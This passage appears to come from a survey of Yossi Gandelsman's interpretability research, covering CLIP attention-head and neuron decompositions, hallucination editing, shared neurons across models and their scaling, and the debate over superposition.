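The heads that respond to written text have had the most direct test. CLIP is vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which it classifies an image of a cat as a goose because the word "Goose" is written across it. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to split each head's output into many features, few of which are active at once. They looked for heads whose features responded to images with little in common except written text. In those heads, they redirected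 the class token's attention away from the patches.

Across five CLIP models, average accuracy on one set of attacked images rose from 45.6 to 82.4 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by one percentage point. This confirms that particular heads carry written text, though Liu and colleagues found them without TextSpan. They criticise the earlier work for not using the way a head moves information across the image and for showing little more than that such heads exist. The criticism is somewhat harsh, since the 2023 paper did split each head's output by patch. Liu and colleagues also leave the heads between the extremes unassigned instead of labelling them "text" or "object".

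Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) extended the approach to other vision transformers in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) applied a related algorithm to models that generate text, ranking heads by how well their outputs match a chosen property, such as colours or numbers. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes how they then intervene on those heads.

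### From heads to neurons

The 2023 method could not explain neurons, because their direct effects on the output are negligible. Ablating a neuron also reveals little, because other neurons that encode the same concept compensate for the loss. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024), Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt instead measured what a neuron contributes to the output through later attention heads.

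When a neuron has activation p(i) at token i, it adds p(i)·w to that token, where w is a vector fixed by training. Each later head then carries part of this to the class token. Adding up all these routes gives the second-order effect:

φ(I) = Σ [p(i) · α(i,l′,h)] · [P · W(l′,h) · w]

The sum runs over all tokens i, all heads h and all layers l′ after the neuron's own. The first bracket depends on the image, while the second depends only on the weights.

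In a ViT-B with 12 layers, the neurons with the largest second-order effects were in layers 8 to 10. Mean-ablating these effects for all the neurons in layer 9 reduced ImageNet accuracy to 29.6 per cent. Ablating the same neurons in the ordinary way, which allows later layers to compensate, reduced it only to 52.3 per cent. Each neuron mattered for fewer than 2 per cent of images, and replacing its effect on the other images with the average reduced accuracy very little.

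They also found that they could approximate each neuron's effect with a single direction in the shared space, whose strength varied by image. In layer 9 this direction explained only 48.2 per cent of the variance, but using the approximation hardly changed accuracy.

They described the direction in words by approximating it as a weighted sum of a few text vectors from a pool of up to 30,000 common words or about 28,000 image descriptions. This gives each phrase a weight, which can be negative, whereas TextSpan describes the range of a head's outputs. Many neurons were polysemantic. One neuron's top words were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and its top images included both cars and boats. Short lists leave out a lot, and accuracy came close to the original only with 128 phrases per neuron.

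Polysemantic neurons can be used to fool CLIP. To make pictures of dogs that CLIP would classify as deer, the researchers chose the 100 neurons most relevant to that distinction and collected the words with the most weight in those neurons' descriptions. A language model wrote scenes containing a dog and some of those words, and an image generator drew them. The researchers then removed pictures that contained a deer or lacked a dog. On average, 22.7% of the generated pictures fooled CLIP, compared with 3.3% when the words were simply those closest in meaning to the distinction. In the other four pairs of classes tested, the method succeeded 5.3% to 8.0% of the time, more often than any alternative. This is a useful check on the descriptions, because wrong ones should not produce working attacks, though most of the pictures did not fool CLIP.

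Using neurons also improved segmentation slightly, from 58.1 mIoU with the 2023 method to 59.0 on the same test. The analysis still doesn't account for the fact that a neuron can change where later heads attend, not just what they carry, or that neurons can affect one another.

### CLIP models built on ResNet

Some CLIP models use a ResNet, a convolutional network, as the image encoder. After each addition, a ResNet sets negative values to zero, so its output is not a simple sum over layers. The last layer is an exception because only an attention layer follows it. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, split the output at this last layer into pairs of one neuron and one attention head that carries the neuron's signal.

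The model kept its full ImageNet accuracy of 70.7 per cent with a single direction per pair, but dropped to 66.9 per cent with a single direction per neuron. Mean-ablating all but the most important 20 per cent of pairs reduced accuracy by about 5 per cent. Pairs can also be more specific than neurons. For example, one neuron responded to butterflies, and one of its pairs responded most to clothing with butterflies on it.

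The text labels did not capture that distinction. The top words for the butterfly-clothing pair were "butterfly", "roses" and "grizzlies", the last two with weights of opposite sign, and its description included no word for clothing. Bu and Gandelsman identified these narrower concepts by having ChatGPT compare the top images and then inspecting the results themselves. Many pairs remain polysemantic, and the method cannot analyze earlier layers.

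For segmentation with several classes per image, the pairs scored 26.2 mIoU. The best earlier method on the same ResNet scored 22.8, and a leading method for ViTs scored 40.1. The pairs may be more useful for tracking how a dataset changes. In a collection of car photographs, the contribution of the pairs for "yellow" correlated with the actual share of yellow cars from year to year, with a coefficient of 0.85.

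### Editing what a captioning model represents

Models that write captions often mention objects that are not in the picture, an error called hallucination. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues, including Gandelsman, studied two such models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations* (2024). In both, an image encoder produces a vector for each part of the image, a small network converts these vectors into a form a language model can process, and the language model writes the caption.

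A language model's final step converts a vector into word probabilities. The logit lens, an existing technique, applies that step to vectors from earlier layers, and the researchers used it on the image vectors. For each object, they took the highest probability of its name at any layer and any position in the image. This "internal confidence" tended to be higher for objects in the image than for absent ones. It also separated real objects from hallucinated ones better than the probability the model gave the word when writing the caption.

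They then removed objects with an algorithm called ProjectAway. If k is an image vector, t is the vector for the object's name and k·t is positive, it replaces k with

k′ = k − α · (k·t / ‖t‖²) · t

With α = 1, this removes everything in k that points along t, much as TextSpan removes a direction it has already chosen. The researchers used larger values, 1.5 for InstructBLIP and 3.5 for LLaVA. When they edited out one object at a time, hallucinated objects disappeared from the caption 83 to 86 per cent of the time, while real objects did so only 7 to 16 per cent of the time. The method can therefore tolerate some mistakes about which objects are hallucinations.

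In the full procedure, they edited out every object whose internal confidence fell below a threshold. On 500 photographs, this reduced InstructBLIP's hallucinated objects from 564 to 419 (25.7 per cent) and LLaVA's from 583 to 444 (23.8 per cent), compared with beam search, a standard way of generating text. Compared with OPERA, an existing method for reducing hallucinations, the improvement was 11 per cent for InstructBLIP and 4 per cent for LLaVA.

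ProjectAway needs no training, but its layers and α must be tuned. The best settings differed between the two models, and very large values of α made the captions nonsensical. Names that span several tokens add noise. Jiang and colleagues report similar performance on hallucinated attributes. They warn that the method may struggle with abstract or longer sentences about attributes or interactions, and they did not test removing a full sentence.

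## Neurons shared across models, repairs to trained models and the move to TTIC, 2023 to 2026

The methods for CLIP describe one model at a time and need its text encoder. In 2023 Gandelsman also worked on a way to compare models without text or labels, by finding neurons in separately trained networks that respond alike to the same images. *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) named these neurons after the Rosetta Stone, which carries one text in three scripts. Their co-authors were Assaf Shocher, who had worked on Double-DIP, and Efros.

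### Matching neurons across vision models

The study covers eight networks. Five analyse images: a ResNet trained on class labels, a ResNet and a ViT trained without labels by a method called DINO, an MAE, and a ResNet version of CLIP. The other three are GANs, which generate images. In the convolutional networks, "neuron" here means one filter's output across the whole image, so its activation is a map with a value for each position.

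To compare a GAN with one of the other networks, the researchers generate 1,600 images with the GAN and run the second network on them. They record every neuron's activation map in both networks, resize the maps to a common grid, and compute the Pearson correlation for each pair of neurons across the two networks, using all images and positions together. Pearson correlation ignores scale, so it doesn't matter if one network's activations are typically larger. They keep a pair only if each neuron is among the other's five best matches, which discards many accidental matches.

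If a neuron in the GAN has a match in each of the five other networks, those six neurons form a set. Several sets often respond to the same concept, so the researchers also match the GAN's neurons with one another and group sets whose GAN neurons are similar. This grouping typically leaves around 50 concepts.

For the ImageNet class "tench", a fish that people tend to hold up for the camera, some shared neurons respond to the fish or to the person's head, hand or shirt. Others respond to contours, shading and skin tone. Network Dissection, an earlier method by David Bau and colleagues, compared neurons with labelled regions of images, so it could find only concepts that someone had labelled. Matching neurons across models can also find unlabelled concepts, but people still have to look at the heatmaps and decide what each set of neurons responds to.

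The GAN helps with that, because the researchers can search for input noise that makes it generate images matching a chosen neuron's activation map. In one case, the generated images showed that a neuron responds to the colour red, when the heatmaps might have suggested that it responds to hats. Matching all the shared neurons at once transfers a photograph's layout to the generated image. Given photographs of dogs, a GAN trained only on cats generated cats in the same poses. The GAN stays fixed in this method, whereas Semantic Pyramid needed a generator specially trained to work from a classifier's activations.

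The same matches also help a GAN reconstruct a given photograph. On 5,000 ImageNet images, adding them raised the PSNR of StyleGAN-XL's reconstructions from 13.99 to 15.42, though the reconstructions remain far from the originals.

Every set must include a GAN neuron, so the method misses concepts that the GAN does not represent, much as AttFind misses attributes that its generator cannot produce. Fifty concepts is also few for networks with thousands of neurons each. The 2023 results show that shared neurons exist, but not how many there are or whether larger models have more.

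### How the shared population grows

In June 2026, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, including Efros and Gandelsman, took up that question in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They count only MLP neurons in transformers and require each neuron in a pair to be the other's single best match. They compare language models from four families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5), ranging from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, on about 10 million tokens of text. Because different models split text into different tokens, the researchers average activations over stretches of text whose boundaries both models share. For vision, they compare image-generating diffusion models with three families of image encoder, up to 5 billion parameters, on 50,000 generated images.

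Each comparison pairs two models of similar size. The number of shared neurons R then follows a power law in the total number of neurons x:

R = c·x^α

The exponent α is between about 0.5 and 0.7 for both language and vision models. At 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times (10^0.6) as many shared neurons, so the proportion that are shared is about 40 per cent of the smaller model's. That figure would be 32 per cent at an exponent of 0.5 and 50 per cent at 0.7.

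The fits are close, with R² around 0.99, but each curve is fitted to only three to six pairs of models, and three points that rise steadily will often lie near a straight line on a logarithmic plot. The agreement between families is better evidence than how close any one fit is.

A larger model has more candidates for matching, so the number of matches might rise by chance alone. Dravid and colleagues tested this by running the same procedure on untrained networks with random weights, and found few matches and no steady growth. They also scrambled the order of the inputs for one model in each pair, so that the procedure compared the two models' activations on different pieces of text. This left only 20 to 100 matches, again with no steady growth. Loosening the matching rule produced more pairs but kept the exponent in a similar range.

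### Why the share might shrink

Their explanation starts from superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by mixing several features in each. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Anthropic, 2022) described the problem behind this hypothesis. Some neurons respond to one clean feature, but such neurons seemed rare in large language models.

Dravid and colleagues treat a network as having a limited budget for keeping features apart. They rank the features by importance and assume that the importance of the feature at rank r falls as r^(−β), with β greater than 1. Each feature has an isolation score s_r, which compares how much of its best neuron's activity comes from that feature with how much comes from everything else. The network then solves

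maximise Σ r^(−β) · log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN

where N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. The logarithm means that isolating a badly mixed feature a little helps more than purifying a clean one. The solution is

s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features up to a cutoff rank r₀, and zero beyond it. The budget fixes the cutoff, which grows as N^(1/β).

Suppose β is 2, and a feature counts as detectable when its score is at least 3. With a budget of 81, the cutoff is rank 10 and the top five features are detectable. Raising the budget about four and a half times, to 361, moves the cutoff to rank 20 but only doubles the number of detectable features, to ten. The fifth feature's score rises from 3 to 15.

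Isolated features are easier to match because the rest of the mixture in each neuron differs between networks. If a feature has a score of 3 in both models, the predicted correlation between its neurons is 0.75. With a score of 15, it is 0.94. The number of shared neurons should therefore also grow as N^(1/β), and an exponent of 0.6 corresponds to a β of about 1.7.

The account is coherent, but the measured exponents test it only weakly. Nobody measured β separately, and every exponent between 0 and 1 corresponds to some β above 1. The paper's simulations reproduce the predicted growth, but the researchers built the predicted isolation scores into the simulated neurons, so the simulations mainly check that the matching procedure can recover those scores.

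### More selective neurons

If this account is right, shared neurons should also become more selective as models grow, while the rest stay mixed. For language models, Dravid and colleagues compared the direction each neuron writes with the direction of every word in the vocabulary, and measured how far the similarity was concentrated on a few words. Concentration rose with model size for shared neurons and stayed near zero for the others. For vision models, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron and asked whether one visual feature explained them all. The proportion judged monosemantic rose with model size among shared neurons and fell among the rest.

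The researchers stress that both measures are proxies. A language neuron that mainly feeds later layers could score low on the vocabulary measure without mixing concepts. A separate test gives some support to GPT-5.4's judgements. After being shown a neuron's top images, it predicted which of ten new images would activate the neuron and was right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But whether a neuron counts as monosemantic also depends on how broad a concept may be. A neuron for cats and dogs is monosemantic only if "mammal" counts as one concept.

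Shared neurons in larger language models also respond more to code and mathematics. All the Pythia models trained on the same mixture of text, so exposure to more code can't explain the shift.

To see how specific such a neuron can be, the researchers took one shared neuron in Pythia-6.9B that responded to JavaScript and used it to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in six programming languages. They scored the selection by F1, which is 1 when the selection contains all the JavaScript and nothing else. Then they trained GPT-2 further on each selection and measured its perplexity on unseen JavaScript. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

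| Selection | F1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | n/a | 6.73 |
| Random functions | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| JavaScript neuron without a match | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Shared JavaScript neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| True labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

A single neuron did almost as well as the true labels. The researchers had chosen it beforehand using other text, which makes the result more convincing. But they tested only one neuron for one language, and compared it with only one unmatched neuron, which turned out to respond to web code more broadly, especially PHP.

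DINOv3, a recent vision model, is an exception to the scaling law. It shows no clear growth in shared neurons, although its predecessor DINOv2 does. Dravid and colleagues suspect the cause is an addition to DINOv3's training that keeps intermediate representations close to their earlier statistics. They also warn that shared neurons may not capture everything models have in common, because attention heads or combinations of neurons may perform shared computations that this matching cannot find.

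### Is superposition real?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, disputed the assumption behind this kind of model in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that the field misread its classic examples of superposition, including one that he had helped to find. Those examples came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier whose last layer contained almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and data the same, and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller versions had broader concepts rather than packing unrelated things together. For example, a smaller version had one neuron for all cars where a larger version had several for different kinds.

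In this account, neurons that seem to do several unrelated jobs usually started with one job and expanded from it. Cammarata's example is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately) have one main job, and that 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. The figure depends on the thresholds used, and Cammarata advises against relying on it.

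Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in Goodfire's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in those experts raised the model's loss, or prediction error, by just 2.9 per cent. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activated it from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, and the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

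The reaction was mixed. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, reports objections from three researchers. Christopher Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the workings of leading models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far.

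*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) raised a more specific challenge by applying the 2.9 per cent limit to 23 open models. As the Gemma 3 models grew, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. That increase makes a large model's computation hard to follow neuron by neuron. It provides little evidence about whether each neuron has one job, and inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90 per cent estimate.

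Other recent work partly supports Cammarata. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a language model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" both for the password tool John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs look unrelated, but its output is the same each time. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

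Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the running sum that layers read from and add to, but not in the MLP neurons. One reason is that a Goodfire method for breaking up a model's weights found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If that holds generally, it contradicts Dravid and colleagues' explanatory model, which assumes more features than neurons. Their counts of shared neurons would still be valid, since they don't depend on that explanation.

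Finding more polysemantic neurons wouldn't settle the matter. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network could have polysemantic neurons without storing more features than it has neurons, if the features lie along directions that don't line up with single neurons. Finding that larger models have more specialised neurons wouldn't settle it either, because both sides predict that.

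The two explanations differ over which concepts share a neuron. Under superposition the grouping is largely arbitrary, so two copies of a model trained from different random starting weights should combine different concepts. If Cammarata is right, the combinations should be related, and researchers could watch them develop from a common origin during training. To test this, they could train several copies and compare the groupings in the neurons that don't match. They could also check whether later layers recover separate features from a mixture of neurons, as superposition requires. Cammarata says that no later neuron did this in the circuit that served as the original evidence.

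### Faults traced to a few neurons

A small number of neurons cause some of the faults in trained models. In large vision transformers, a few patch tokens, often in plain background, take on extremely large values. Later layers attend to them heavily, which leaves stray bright spots in the attention maps. The earlier remedy was to retrain the model with extra tokens, called registers, to absorb these values.

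*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), which Gandelsman co-wrote, traces the large values to a sparse set of neurons in models including CLIP and DINOv2. The fix adds one untrained token when the model runs and shifts those neurons' high activations from the patches to that token. This makes the attention maps cleaner, and results on several vision tasks are comparable to those of models retrained with registers.

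Language models have a related fault. When asked to repeat one word many times, they often drift into unrelated text. Yona, Hayes and colleagues, including Gandelsman, explained this in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025). Language models normally attend heavily to the first token of a text, which a few neurons mark with a large value. An attention head that averages over many copies of one word produces nearly the same output as it would for that word alone at the start of a text. After a long repetition, the model therefore treats later copies as first tokens too. A targeted correction to this mechanism fixes the failure without harming the model's general performance.

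Gandelsman has also co-written work on weaknesses in the safeguards of AI models.

### The post at TTIC and his stated aims

The 2026 scaling paper already lists TTIC as Gandelsman's affiliation. In mid-2026, he wrote on his website that he would start there in September, and he invited Ph.D. students to apply to his lab. He also described himself there as a research scientist at Reve, which develops image-generation models.

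In the abstract of his January 2025 talk at the Technion, Gandelsman presents interpretation mainly as a way to find bugs in models and improve them without further training. His examples include removing spurious cues from CLIP, reducing hallucinations in captions, and finding new ways to edit a person's identity in diffusion models. He lists better interpretation techniques, "continual model correction" and scientific discovery as future directions. The TTIC profile describes a similar programme of understanding and improving models, covering language as well as vision. Neither text includes a position on AI risk or regulation.
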